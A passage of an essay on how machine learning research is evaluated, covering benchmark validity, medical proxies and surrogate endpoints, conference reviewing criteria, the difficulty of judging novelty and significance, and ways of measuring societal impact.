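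A power company also needs to know how uncertain a forecast is, which GraphCast doesn't report. WeatherBench gives the models data that scientists have already cleaned up with physical models, whereas live data may be noisier. Users can add their own measures to WeatherBench, so the company could penalise overestimates of sunshine more than underestimates, because expecting too much solar power could cause a blackout. Without such changes, the ranking is useful evidence about forecasting but isn't enough to decide which program to buy.

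The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 raised the question of what we can learn about people from low scores. Sociologists had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years. Teams submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, including school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs.

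The results don't show that life events are inherently unpredictable, because the best models may not be close to the best possible and the survey may not have measured everything relevant. The survey had almost 13,000 variables, about three for every family, which makes it hard to learn which ones matter. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the families and found influences that the survey had missed. One girl, for example, had better grades than the models predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family. Another study, of people in their forties, predicted hourly wages with a score of 0.53. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions of individual life events are likely to be poor overall, particularly for young people from marginalised groups, and that simple models often do about as well as complex ones.

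### When the benchmark's name is the claim

Descriptions of language model benchmarks often assume that they measure "reasoning" or "safety", which are much harder to define than tomorrow's temperature. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 such benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks, and only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

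The choice of questions can also undermine a conclusion. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. The problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score may not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

One way to test whether a benchmark measures the ability it is labeled with is to compare how it and other benchmarks rank the same models. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models in a similar order, and should agree less with a benchmark that measures something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed with each other as strongly as benchmarks for the same ability. Safety benchmarks with the same label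 often agreed only weakly.

The most worrying case was BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their scores on reasoning benchmarks than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. A company could therefore raise a model's BBQ accuracy by improving its reasoning, and readers might think the model had become less prejudiced. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

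These correlations can't prove that a benchmark is invalid. Two safety benchmarks may give conflicting results because they define safety in different but reasonable ways, and Desai and colleagues had to judge which benchmarks belonged under the same label. But a developer who claims to have reduced bias should at least be able to show improvement on more than one bias benchmark.

### High scores that did not carry over

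Liao and colleagues distinguish a learning problem, which is a particular data set with a scoring rule, from the broader task it represents. Researchers usually assume that a method that improves on the learning problem will also help with the task. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many researchers took on an obviously important task and built programs to detect the disease or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans.

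Karl and colleagues cite Roberts and colleagues' 2021 review of this work. Roberts and colleagues identified 2,212 studies, kept 62 after screening for quality, and found that none of the models in those 62 was fit for clinical use. They blamed flawed methods and biased data. For example, some studies took their Covid-19 images from adults and their comparison images from a collection of X-rays of young children. A program could score well on such data by learning to tell children from adults. Many studies also used few images or did not test their program on patients from elsewhere.

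Detecting Covid-19 was plainly a worthwhile goal, and a program that did it as well as the scores implied might have been useful. The scores were misleading because the data didn't represent the patients doctors would see. Researchers had also worked in a hurry during the first year of the pandemic, so the review is better evidence of how badly benchmark results can mislead than of how often they do.

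Even good test data may leave out the person using the program. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants had to work out what to do. Some had help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

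| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a language model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. The transcripts suggest two reasons. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message lacked important information. The models' replies included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many people left it out of their final answer. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

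The researchers then gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while people using it on the matching scenario scored below 20 per cent. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted real people's results.

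The participants were reading about invented patients, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully. All three models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how well people would do with today's models. But it does show that an exam score isn't enough to find out, because the exam includes all the relevant facts and doesn't require anyone to act on the model's answer.

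Few evaluations of language models in health care come close to testing real care. A review in the medical journal JAMA found that only one in 20 used real patient data, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

### Medicine's own proxies

Karl and colleagues think results are easier to judge in medicine than in machine learning. A medication succeeds if it makes more people healthy more quickly than existing ones do, a metric they call "above reproach". A higher score on ImageNet doesn't show that a computer vision method is an improvement outside the benchmark.

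This is a fair description of medicine's goal, but measuring it is often impractical. A trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and take years. Many trials therefore measure something quicker, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that is supposed to predict what happens to patients. These measurements are called surrogate endpoints. They are proxies, like benchmark scores, and can fail for similar reasons.

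The best-known failure involved heart drugs. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these heartbeats, and many doctors assumed they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that assumption on patients whose irregular heartbeats had already responded to treatment, and found that the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who received either drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo.

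Wagstaff's example of worthwhile machine learning also relies on a proxy. Warrick and colleagues worked with doctors on a program that detects when a baby isn't getting enough oxygen during birth. It could have caught half of the cases early enough for doctors to intervene, with a false alarm rate of 7.5 per cent. These figures are far more informative than accuracy on irises. Wagstaff wrote that the system "literally saves babies", but the clinical trials were still to come. Earlier detection can reduce brain injuries only if doctors notice the alarm, believe it and act in time.

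Measuring real outcomes still leaves some disputes unresolved. A cancer treatment may lengthen patients' lives while making those lives much more unpleasant, and "more people healthy more quickly" gives no rule for weighing the extra time against the unpleasantness.

Karl and colleagues are right that medicine has an advantage, but it comes more from institutions than from a perfect metric. Medical researchers have an established way to test a proxy against the outcome it is meant to predict, and the heart drug trial shows that they sometimes use it even when the answer seems obvious. In machine learning, a benchmark can stay in use for a decade without anyone running an equivalent test.

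### Methods meant for every field

Many machine learning researchers would reply that results in one domain aren't enough to judge the general methods they develop. A better way to train neural networks might help with weather forecasts, translation and X-rays. Its inventors can't run a clinical trial or field test for every possible use, and a failure in one hospital might be due more to that hospital's data than to the method. In *Dead Zone of Accountability*, Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) reject the related belief that the proper job of machine learning scientists is to build general models and measure their computational performance, and that social benefits are outside their expertise.

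The history of the field partly supports this reply. AlexNet won a contest to label photographs, and anyone who judged it by the usefulness of those labels would have missed its importance. Evidence that ImageNet's rankings hold on very different pictures also suggests that researchers can compare general methods without first finding a practical use for each.

A claim that a method is general needs evidence from several domains, and using the same metric in each doesn't make the results comparable. Wagstaff proposes reporting the benefits in each domain's own terms. If one method earned a tyre business an extra $10,000 a year and also spared 300 patients unnecessary surgery, that would show it was both powerful and widely useful. An average gain of two points across the same two data sets would show much less. Wagstaff also suggests that journals publish short comments by independent experts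 in the relevant field, since the inventors of a general method can't be expected to know how much a two-point gain matters to a surgeon.

As with Qiu's ladder of claims, the evidence a paper needs depends on its claims, so it needs a test with doctors only if it claims to help them. Kou and colleagues go further, arguing that even purely theoretical research can carry implicit claims of social benefit, which researchers should state openly and defend. That seems too demanding for a theorem with no obvious use. Their stronger complaint is that even in the application tracks of large conferences, papers still tend to rely exclusively on standard data sets, where researchers can't justify that choice by appealing to the generality of their methods.

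Work aimed at one domain can also be useful more generally. *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a method built for one application may be relevant across the field, and that a new application can reveal requirements that the usual benchmarks don't test. However, researchers who start from an application may have trouble publishing at the main conferences. Their data and goals often differ from those of the standard benchmarks, so they test on something else, and reviewers who expect the usual results are often confused when they are missing.

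## What reviewers are asked to judge, and why novelty and significance are hard to assess

Reviewers who miss the usual benchmark results in a paper can't point to a rule that requires them. NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* set out four criteria and explain each with a handful of questions, which in shortened form are:

| Criterion | Questions for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Quality | Is the work sound and complete? Does the evidence support the claims? Are the authors honest about weaknesses? |
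| Clarity | Is the paper well organised? Does it tell an expert enough to reproduce the results? |
| Significance | Will other people use the ideas or build on them? Does the paper handle a difficult task better than earlier work? Does it add to knowledge, or offer unique data or a unique approach? |
| Originality | Does the paper offer new insights, tasks or methods, or a well-reasoned new combination of old techniques? Is it clear how it differs from earlier work? |

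Reviewers can judge quality and clarity largely from the paper itself, by checking a proof or noticing that an experiment lacks a baseline. To judge originality, they also need to know what other people have already done. Significance depends mostly on what other people will do after the paper appears.

Only one of these questions, under significance, mentions doing better than earlier work, and "better" need not mean more accurate. NeurIPS also exempts theory papers from having to beat the state of the art. It has broadened its idea of originality, too. In 2014, it asked reviewers whether the problem, approach or combination of techniques was new, according to the instructions reproduced in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2026 instructions add that a paper can be original without a new method, for example by reporting something learned from testing existing methods.

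ICML's *2026 Reviewer Instructions* use nearly the same four criteria, which they call soundness, presentation, significance and originality. Reviewers rate each from 1 to 4, then give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. They are told to judge soundness separately from impact, since whether a paper is correct doesn't depend on how exciting it is. ICLR's *2026 Reviewer Guide* instead asks what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the evidence supports the claims, and how significant the work is. It says twice that a paper doesn't need state-of-the-art results.

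AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, comes closest to requiring that a paper beat its baselines. The review form in its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) gives examples for each level of significance. "Well-supported empirical improvements" count as significant, while results "similar to baselines" are an example of "not significant". Strong theoretical insights also count as significant, and the form has a separate box for unconventional contributions such as new problems. But a reviewer following these examples would probably rate an ordinary methods paper that only matches its baselines as not significant.

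The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) avoids this difficulty by requiring less for acceptance. According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, a paper needs convincing evidence for its claims and clearly communicated findings that would interest some of the journal's readers. If a paper's claims go further than the evidence, its authors can run more experiments or claim less. Reviewers who aren't sure whether anyone would be interested in the findings should assume that someone would. TMLR deliberately avoids the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and uses separate labels, such as "Outstanding", for the more speculative judgement of how much a paper matters.

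A large conference would have trouble accepting every paper that is sound and interesting to somebody. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of its submissions, so if more than a quarter meet that standard, reviewers need another way to choose among them.

The organisers of language-processing conferences have gone furthest in telling reviewers what not to write. ACL Rolling Review lists common objections that often aren't real weaknesses, including that the results are unsurprising or negative, that the method is too simple, and that it doesn't beat the state of the art. It says that state-of-the-art results are "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution". A method might instead be more efficient, fairer or easier to interpret, and failing to beat the state of the art matters only if the authors claimed to have done so. The warning arose because, as ACL's *Reviewing Advice*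 for 2021 reports, some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that fell short of the state of the art.

### Why nobody can be sure that an idea is new

A reviewer who calls an idea new is claiming that nobody has published it before. Karl and colleagues cite a count of more than 4,000 papers on artificial intelligence a month in 2023. Someone who read ten a day would have read fewer than a tenth of them. Since then, ACL Rolling Review (2026) has received about 17,000 submissions in a single cycle. ICML's confidence scale lets a reviewer choose the second-highest level, "confident", while accepting that they may not know some of the related work.

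One earlier paper is enough to prove that an idea isn't new, but no search can prove that it is. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review papers, checks reviewers' statements about novelty against papers found by a search. It counts a verdict of "novel" as supported whenever the search finds no close match, but counts "not novel" as fully supported only if the search finds the specific paper that had the idea first. Human reviewers called the contribution novel in 62 per cent of their statements about novelty, and two AI reviewers did so in 83 and 41 per cent of theirs.

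Conferences mostly put the burden of proof on the reviewer who doubts a paper's novelty. AISTATS reviewers who call a result incremental or already known have to name the publication that shows it. ACL Rolling Review lets authors report a reviewer who writes "not novel" without a reference. These rules protect authors from lazy dismissals they can't answer. But a reviewer who half remembers a similar paper and can't find it should probably drop the objection, so some old ideas will pass as new.

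Novelty also depends partly on dates. ICLR authors don't have to compare their work with anything published in the two months before the deadline, or with work that exists only as a preprint. ACL Rolling Review's limit is three months. Some rule like this is necessary because people often have the same idea at about the same time. Karl and colleagues mention GoogLeNet and VGG, two influential image-recognition networks that separate teams developed in parallel. If one team had finished a year earlier, the other's work would have looked less original, even though its ideas would have been the same.

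Better search tools solve only part of the problem, because someone still has to decide how much a project must differ from existing work to count as new. *rTaste* (2026) had two recent language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each search the literature and label research projects proposed by AI models as equivalent to existing work, a close variant of it, or distinct. The two models' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 40 per cent agreement, for instance, a kappa of 0.27 means that the models agreed on about 56 per cent of the projects. Some of the disagreement could come from the searches rather than the judgements, because the models may have found different papers.

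### Different kinds of novelty

Even reviewers who had read all the earlier work could disagree about a paper's novelty, because a paper can be new in several ways. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) distinguishes new theories, new methods and new results. Conference guidelines also list new problems and new combinations of old techniques as kinds of novelty.

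Reviewers used several of these meanings in the ICLR 2026 comments collected in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026). One praised a paper on judging image quality for robots and similar machines because it defined a "completely new" research problem. Another praised a mathematical change to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, as the first such attempt "I have seen". That wording rightly limits the claim to what the reviewer has read.

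A third reviewer criticised a 3D object detection system as mainly the "procedural integration of existing components", and named the four programs it combined. NeurIPS and ICML both accept a new combination as original if the authors explain the reasoning behind it well. The criticism may be fair under those rules, because the reviewer also complained that the paper offered no analytical insight. But a reviewer could have described AlexNet in much the same way, since it was largely an old network design trained on graphics cards.

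*Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) examined how reviewers discussed novelty in 182 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Some gave one verdict on the whole paper, while others compared each contribution separately with earlier work. Some looked for a new method, while others considered the system as a whole and adjusted their expectations to the maturity of the field. One researcher identified these patterns by reading the reviews, and the papers were chosen because their reviewers discussed novelty at length, so the patterns may not be typical. Still, they suggest that two reviewers can disagree about a paper's novelty because they are judging different things.

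Simple ideas can also seem obvious once explained. Breiman's method for finding which variables matter, by shuffling one at a time, takes a single sentence to explain, and someone who has just heard it may feel they could have thought of it. Reviewers are less likely to call a complicated method obvious if they struggled to follow it. ACL Rolling Review advises reviewers to consider a paper's question and method before its results, because hindsight can make a finding seem obvious. It also reminds them that a simple method is preferable if it solves the problem, since it is less likely to break and easier to use.

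### Significance as a forecast

NeurIPS and ICML both ask reviewers whether other people are likely to use a paper's ideas or build on them. To earn ICML's "accept" recommendation, a paper should matter a great deal to one part of the field, or a fair amount to several. Reviewers have to predict this before most of the people who might use the paper have seen it.

Weather forecasters can improve because they find out the next day whether they were right, but reviewers may wait ten years to learn whether a paper was significant, and by then they have probably forgotten it. Reviewers' decisions can also affect the outcome they are trying to predict. A paper at a leading conference gets more attention, so people may ignore a rejected paper because of the rejection rather than because the idea was weak.

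*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) is a well-documented case. The paper proposed a way to generate new examples that resemble the training data, such as pictures of handwritten digits, by training two neural networks against each other. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures. The other, the discriminator, receives both real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each one is real. The discriminator is trained to make fewer mistakes, while the generator is trained to produce pictures that the discriminator mistakes for real ones.

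If the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and artificial pictures, its best possible estimate for a picture x is

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_real(x) and p_gen(x) measure how likely such a picture is to come from the real data and from the generator. If a certain kind of 7 is three times as common among the real pictures, the best estimate is 3/4. The generator can then fool the discriminator more often by producing more 7s of that kind. Once its pictures are distributed exactly like the real ones, the best estimate is 1/2 for every picture, and the discriminator can only guess.

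Lotfi and colleagues point out that the paper explicitly did not claim that its pictures were better than those from existing methods. It presented its results as a sign of the framework's potential. In the reviews NeurIPS has made public, one reviewer found the idea "interesting and seemingly novel" and wanted to accept the paper, but called the theory "primitive" and the experiments "pretty basic". Another, whom Lotfi and colleagues quote, thought the paper "may not yet be quite strong enough". The conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

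The reviewers' criticisms seem to have been fair. The paper was important for its idea of training two networks against each other, and a score for the quality of its first pictures would have been little guide to that importance. Lotfi and colleagues use the case to show what evaluation misses, but it is not an ideal example, because the reviewers didn't miss the idea. The conference accepted the paper even though its experiments were basic and it made no claim to a record, and at least one reviewer supported it for its idea.

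*Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) lists several decisions that turned out worse. NeurIPS rejected the 2014 paper on knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one and later became standard practice. ICLR at first rejected Adam, now one of the most common methods for adjusting a network during training, and then reversed the decision. NeurIPS also rejected a paper that won a best-paper award at ICLR 2025 a few months later, and its senior author said that its key contributions had not changed much in between. The list doesn't give the reviewers' reasons, so some of the papers may have been rejected for unclear writing or weak experiments rather than because reviewers underestimated their future influence.

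### Uses that nobody planned

Lotfi and colleagues think some of this importance is impossible to forecast. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function and later became useful for another. Small bones in the mammalian ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Similarly, in research, Bernhard Riemann worked out a geometry of curved spaces in 1854 with no physical use in mind, and Einstein needed it for general relativity about sixty years later.

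Their best example from machine learning is backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to change each adjustable number in a neural network to reduce its error. Its mathematical core appeared in 1970 in Seppo Linnainmaa's master's thesis, which was written in Finnish about rounding errors in computer calculations and didn't mention neural networks. Paul Werbos, who applied the technique to neural networks in a 1974 thesis, was trying to model political forecasting. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in machine learning only in 1986. No reviewer in 1970 could have predicted that the thesis would matter to machine learning, and no benchmark of the time would have shown it.

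A more recent example is U-Net, a network designed in 2015 to outline structures in medical images. Five years later, other researchers made it the core of programs that generate pictures from noise.

Lotfi and colleagues argue from such cases that some ideas become valuable only when new problems, data or hardware arrive. Until then, the ideas survive only if people publish them, teach them and work on them. If the whole field selects work by one rule, ideas that do badly under that rule can't survive. They conclude that selecting work by benchmark scores harms the field in a way that no score measures.

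The history of neural networks somewhat supports this. In the late 1990s, support vector machines, a rival technique, did better on the benchmarks of the day, and most researchers moved to them. The scores were correct, but they were a very poor guide to which technique would do better later, because they came from a time of small datasets and slow computers. A minority kept working on neural networks, and when larger datasets and graphics cards arrived, they had much more to work with.

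The obvious weakness of the argument is survivorship bias. Everyone in these stories turned out to be right, and nobody tells stories about ideas that scored badly and stayed useless. Suppose a field produced 1,000 ideas, half with high scores and half with low ones:

| | Later became important | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 40 | 460 |
| Low score | 10 | 490 |

A reviewer who can select 500 ideas would do well to choose the highest-scoring ones, since these would include 40 of the 50 important ideas. This is true even though a historian could fill a book with the ten low-scoring ideas that changed the field.

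But the table might be misleading, because it can count an idea as important only if the idea survived long enough for someone to use it. If another 30 of the low-scoring ideas would have become important had anyone published them, the true figure for that row is also 40, and the score doesn't predict importance. Because nobody can count such ideas, survivorship bias makes the success stories look more typical than they are, and may also hide how many important ideas a selection rule has rejected.

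Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't observe what was lost. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will turn out to matter. They also cite Klinger and colleagues, who found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing, but they acknowledge that computing costs and the dominance of industry contributed to this too. The comparison with conservation is a reasonable argument for keeping some variety, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to keep or what to give up for it.

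Lotfi and colleagues admit that they cannot distinguish a neglected idea with a great future from one that deserves neglect, and would still require the work to excel in some other way, such as rigour or conceptual clarity. A conference could follow this advice by accepting some strong papers with ordinary scores. But the advice doesn't help a reviewer show that a particular paper is one of them, since any paper with an ordinary score might have a great future.

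### Shared criteria, different verdicts

Even if reviewers agreed on how novel and significant a paper is, they might still disagree about whether to accept it, for a reason that Thomas Kuhn gave for disagreements between scientists in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977). Kuhn named five standard features of a good theory. It is accurate, meaning that it agrees with observation. It is consistent, both internally and with other accepted theories. It has broad scope, explaining more than it was designed to. It is simple, and it is fruitful, revealing new phenomena or new connections between known ones. Kuhn thought that all scientists shared these criteria but that they couldn't settle every choice between theories.

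One difficulty is that each criterion is imprecise. For example, two astronomers who both valued simplicity could disagree about whether Copernicus's sun-centred system was simpler than Ptolemy's earth-centred one. Working out a planet's exact position took about as much labour in either system, but Copernicus needed less machinery to explain, in broad terms, why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky.

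The other difficulty is that the criteria can conflict, and then people have to decide how much each one counts. The same thing can happen with ICML's four criteria. Suppose Paper A improves a well-known benchmark by carefully refining an existing network. Paper B proposes an unusual way to train networks, but only equals the best existing score. Two reviewers agree completely on the ratings:

| | Soundness | Presentation | Significance | Originality |
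|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Paper B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| First reviewer's weights | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Second reviewer's weights | 20% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The first reviewer's weighted average is 3.2 for Paper A and 2.7 for Paper B. The second reviewer's is 2.2 for Paper A and 3.3 for Paper B. If there is room for only one paper, they will choose different papers, even though they agree on every rating and neither has misread anything.

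With presentation fixed at 10 per cent, Paper B scores higher than Paper A if originality counts for more than 22.5 per cent, and lower if it counts for less. ICML gives reviewers no weights, and only asks them to explain in their final justification how they weighed the criteria.

Kuhn called such criteria "values", a word that some philosophers think makes the choice between theories sound too free. John Norton objects in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* that people can hold opposite values without either being wrong, whereas criteria for choosing theories aren't a matter of taste. Howard Sankey similarly holds in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science* that scientific norms are justified if they reliably lead to the truth, but he accepts that scientists need judgement to decide how much each norm matters in a given case.

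If Norton and Sankey are right, the second reviewer's 50 per cent weight on originality could be wrong in the way a forecast can be. Finding out would mean checking which weights pick out the papers that later prove valuable. That takes years and, as before, nobody learns what the rejected papers would have led to.

### How the score fills the gap

Reviewers have to judge a paper's novelty and significance even though they can't know the whole literature or foresee how the paper will be used. They can turn to the results table, because a higher score is at least some evidence that a method will be useful.

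Karl and colleagues think that the habit of treating performance as a stand-in for a paper's worth reinforces itself. When conferences publish mostly papers that beat the state of the art, researchers learn to submit only such papers and abandon projects that don't produce a winning score. Eventually, thousands of papers a month all seem to surpass the best existing method.

Having several reviewers also helps less when they all use the same shortcut. Averaging scores can cancel out individual mistakes when three people judge a paper independently, but if all three rely on the same table, they will tend to make the same mistake, and averaging won't remove it. Lotfi and colleagues make this point about peer review in general, and Bouthillier and colleagues found the same problem with repeated training runs that share one data split.

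The largest relevant analysis of real reviews only partly supports Karl and colleagues. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, collected more than 74,000 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. For a sample of 4,000 papers, they had a language model label the strengths and weaknesses in each review. They then fitted a statistical model that used those labels, together with the length of the reviewer's comments, to predict whether the reviewer's first rating was low, just below the borderline, just above it or high. The size of each coefficient shows how strongly a feature separated these groups:

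| Feature of the review | Average size of coefficient |
|---|---|
| Criticism of novelty or contribution | 0.47 |
| Criticism of experiments | 0.32 |
| Length of the criticism | 0.25 |
| Praise for writing | 0.23 |
| Praise for results | 0.19 |
| Praise for novelty or contribution | 0.18 |

Reviewers don't seem to judge papers mainly by their scores. Criticism of novelty had by far the strongest link with the rating, and praise for good results had a slightly weaker link than praise for good writing. Criticism of the results, such as that the gains were marginal, wasn't among the leading features.

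There are several reasons not to take this as a refutation. The category for novelty and contribution included complaints that a paper was only an "incremental improvement", which can easily mean that the score didn't rise much. Weak or missing baselines were among the most common complaints about experiments, and reviewers who raise them are questioning whether the paper has really beaten its rivals. And if Karl and colleagues are right that researchers seldom submit papers without a winning score, almost every paper in the sample had one. A winning score then couldn't explain why some papers got better ratings than others, even if a paper without one would have no chance.

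The statistical model was also a weak predictor, scoring 0.49 with all the features and 0.43 with only the length of the comments, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Besides, reviewers choose which reasons to state in a written review. A reviewer unimpressed by a small gain may well write "limited novelty", since under the guidelines, reviewers should not reject a paper for its score.

*Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) includes a checklist of how reviewers behave. According to the checklist, a perceived lack of novelty is among the most common reasons for rejection in the reviews it covers, and being the first to tackle a problem is a main reason for acceptance. Under the same checklist, running experiments isn't enough, and the results must show a convincing gain over strong baselines. In practice, reviewers seem to want both a new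 idea and a convincing gain, which is more than any of the general conference guidelines require.

AI reviewers may focus on the results table even more than human reviewers do. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) grouped the weaknesses that people and three language models pointed out. Weak comparison with baselines was especially common in the models' reviews, while people more often complained that a paper said too little about how much computing its method needed. A missing baseline is easy to spot from the text alone, but a reviewer who has tried to run such systems may be quicker to ask how much computing they need.

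Reviewers may also mistake polish, as well as performance, for substance. Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied more than 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 and found that clearer writing and earlier submission were both associated with a higher chance of acceptance. Papers submitted at least a week before the deadline had an acceptance rate of 44.0 per cent, against 38.9 per cent overall. This could also be because well-organised teams do better research.

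Past reviews can't separate these explanations, because papers with better scores differ from the rest in many other ways. A direct test would give reviewers two versions of the same paper, identical except that the new method beats existing methods in one and only matches them in the other. It would then compare the reviewers' ratings for novelty and significance, as well as their overall recommendations.

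## Assessing societal impact

When reviewers assess significance, they are mostly guessing what other researchers will do with a paper. Wagstaff wanted the field to measure how its work benefits people outside it, in units such as dollars saved, lives preserved or effort reduced. Before choosing a problem, researchers would also consider how many people, species or countries a solution would affect and how good it would have to be to improve on current practice. It might not have to be very good. In Wagstaff's analogy, a neighbour who runs two miles to fetch a doctor for a sick child doesn't need to run at Olympic speed as long as the doctor arrives in time.

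Wagstaff proposed six Impact Challenges as examples of worthwhile goals. The right-hand column suggests what evidence would show that someone had met each one.

| Challenge | Evidence of success |
|---|---|
| 1. A law or legal decision that relies on a machine learning analysis | A judgment or legislative record that gives the analysis as a reason, and grounds for thinking the outcome depended on it |
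| 2. $100 million saved through better decisions | Costs with the system, compared with the costs of similar decisions made without it |
| 3. A conflict between nations averted through high-quality translation | Records suggesting that worse translation would have led to conflict |
| 4. A 50 per cent reduction in cybersecurity break-ins | Break-ins at protected organisations, compared with similar unprotected ones |
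| 5. A human life saved through a diagnosis or intervention that a system recommended | Fewer deaths in a randomised trial |
| 6. A 10 per cent rise in one country's Human Development Index because of a machine learning system | The rise, compared with what would have happened without the system |

There is good evidence that researchers have met the fifth. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review of clinical studies, describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients and 39 doctors. A program read patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. For a randomly chosen group, it sent the doctor a report and a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of this group had died, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other patients. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 56 fewer deaths. The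 reduction was mainly among patients whom the program had classified as high-risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. Nobody can identify the patients who would have died without a warning, but the same is true of most life-saving drugs.

Similar tools don't always show a clear benefit. Another randomised trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a program designed to detect hearts that pump too little blood. The death rate was 4.3 per cent with the program and 4.5 per cent without it, and chance could easily explain the difference. The data were compatible with effects from 16 per cent fewer deaths to 17 per cent more, so a modest benefit remains possible. But doctors ordered heart ultrasounds for about 17 per cent of patients in both groups, which suggests that the program did little to change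 whom they examined further.

It is harder to tell whether anyone has met the other five. For the first, a judge might mention a program's output in a decision that the rest of the evidence already supported. A company could test the second by using the system for a random half of its decisions. Without such a comparison, a claim to have saved $100 million depends on an estimate of what the old decisions would have cost. Break-ins are hard to count because better defences also detect attacks that would once have gone unnoticed, so the recorded number can rise as security improves.

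The third and sixth may be impossible to verify. A war that didn't happen leaves little evidence, and even the diplomats involved may not know what prevented it. The Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income on a scale from 0 to 1. A country at 0.60 would have to reach 0.66. That usually takes years, during which its government, harvests and trade would also change.

### Credit, delay and who benefits

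Even the heart trial doesn't show how much credit any one paper deserves. Suppose the program could not have existed without five earlier papers. Each team could then say that its paper prevented all 56 deaths, and together they would claim 280. Any rule for dividing the credit would be partly arbitrary, and reviewers would have to apply it before anyone had built the program.

Most evidence of impact is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial. *Patient Benefits in the Context of Sepsis-Related AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* reviews tools that warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It found 14 articles reporting lower mortality, with relative reductions of 13 to 75 per cent. Only six of the 14 were prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time. Three were retrospective, and the rest were reviews or news reports from institutions.

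A sepsis alarm can appear to reduce mortality without saving anyone. In a hypothetical hospital, doctors diagnose 100 cases of sepsis a year, and 20 of those patients die. The hospital then installs an alarm, which leads the doctors to diagnose another 25 mild cases a year in patients who would have recovered anyway. Twenty patients still die, but now out of 125, so the death rate falls from 20 to 16 per cent. The hospital could truthfully report this as a 20 per cent relative reduction in mortality. To measure the alarm's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it (the counterfactual).

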